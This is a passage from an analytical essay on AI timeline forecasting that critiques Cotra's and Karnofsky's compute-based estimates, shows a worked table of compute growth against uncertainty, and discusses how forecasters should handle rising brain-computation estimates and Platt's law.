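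Karnofsky's limits for 2036 are less secure than his later ones. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's conservative, best-guess and aggressive results, which give chances of 2%, 18% and 45% by 2036 and medians of 2090, 2050 and 2040. Someone who accepted her conservative inputs would put the chance below Karnofsky's floor of 10%. His ceiling of 50% is even less secure, because the growth rates that Epoch AI later measured move her model's median to about 2031, which puts the chance by 2036 above 50%.

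To rule out early dates for AI, we would need to know the minimum computation it requires, and we can't get that from the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power can help to show that hardware will no longer be the obstacle after some date, but not that AI must wait until then. Karnofsky accepts something close to this, since he doesn't think Cotra's work should change the mind of anyone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

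### Two ways to misuse the error bar

Some people see a huge range and conclude that they can infer nothing from the estimate and that AI must be far off. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Others think the range hardly matters, because hardware is growing exponentially and will soon exceed even its highest values.

A small example shows what both leave out. Suppose a forecaster thinks training human-level AI will take between 1 and 10^12 times as much compute as the largest training run so far, and considers each of the twelve orders of magnitude equally likely. The slower rate below is the measured growth in physical compute, and the faster one also counts gains from better algorithms.

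| Growth per year | Chance of enough compute within 5 years | Within 10 years | Time to cross the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | 23% | 46% | 22 years |
| 10.7× | 43% | 86% | 12 years |
| 10.7× for five years, then 1.49× | 43% | 50% | 45 years |

Although the range covers a factor of a trillion, it implies almost a one-in-four chance of enough compute within five years, even at the slower rate. To conclude that AI is far off, the forecaster would need a reason to put most of her probability near the top of the range, and not knowing how much compute is required doesn't give her one.

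Humbali, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue, makes a more sophisticated version of the same mistake. He argues that anyone who might be wrong should spread their probability over more years, which pushes the median later. But doubt about a forecast can move the date in either direction. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It is extremely spread out, yet it makes the very confident claim that there is about a 99% chance of no human-level AI in the next thousand years.

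The table also shows why the range matters even when growth is exponential. If growth falls after five years to 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which AI chips improve per dollar, the last orders of magnitude take four decades. The median date moves only from about six years away to ten, so a forecaster who looks only at the middle of the range would miss most of the effect. The invented Moravec makes this error when he says that being wrong by three orders of magnitude would delay his forecast by just ten years. At the rate in the real *Mind Children*, a tenfold gain every five years, the delay would be fifteen years.

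All these figures are chances of having enough compute, not of having AI. If the forecaster gives only a 50% chance that the right software would also exist within five years, her 43% falls to about 21%. Both misuses leave out the odds of having the software, and measuring the brain more precisely wouldn't supply them.

### How to respond to creep

If estimates of the brain's computing power have been rising, whether a forecaster should add another order of magnitude in advance depends on why the estimates rose.

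An increase in an estimate needs no correction if the author was answering a different question. Bostrom's figure rose from 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 because the later one described a more detailed simulation. A forecaster should choose the level of detail that fits the argument and ignore changes that come from switching levels.

If the estimates share a known bias, the forecaster should shift the range to correct for it. Anyone who can predict the direction of their next revision should revise now. A physicist who noticed that each new value for the electron's charge was a little higher than the last had good reason to expect the true value to be higher still. Yudkowsky likewise moves his expected dates for AI slightly later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed.

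If revisions are large but unpredictable in direction, the forecaster should widen the range to cover changes of that size. Moravec raised his estimate tenfold twice, so an error bar of a factor of three either way would have been too narrow both times. Carlsmith's mechanistic range already extends a hundredfold on each side of 10^15, so it does not need widening for this reason.

Past revisions give little reason to shift the brain figure. Moravec's estimate rose and Kurzweil's fell, while the median of the synapse counts did not change. Extending Moravec's average rise for another twenty years would add 1.7 orders of magnitude, but that average comes from two revisions by one man, and two revisions in random directions would go the same way half the time.

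Unlike estimates of the brain's computing power, the computation needed to build AI falls predictably as people learn more. Yudkowsky estimates that the move from evolution-like search to present training methods has already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. A forecaster should include that decline as algorithmic progress, as Cotra did, though she assumed too slow a rate. Lowering the brain figure as well would count the same improvement twice.

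Forecast dates may creep too. Yudkowsky cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, so the predicted date gets a year later every year. Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts fit the law closely, and a reader who fitted a line to them agreed. The fit improved when the reader dropped every date beyond 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead. A forecaster who added years in 2020 because of the law would have moved in the wrong direction, since Cotra cut about a decade from her own median forecast within two years.
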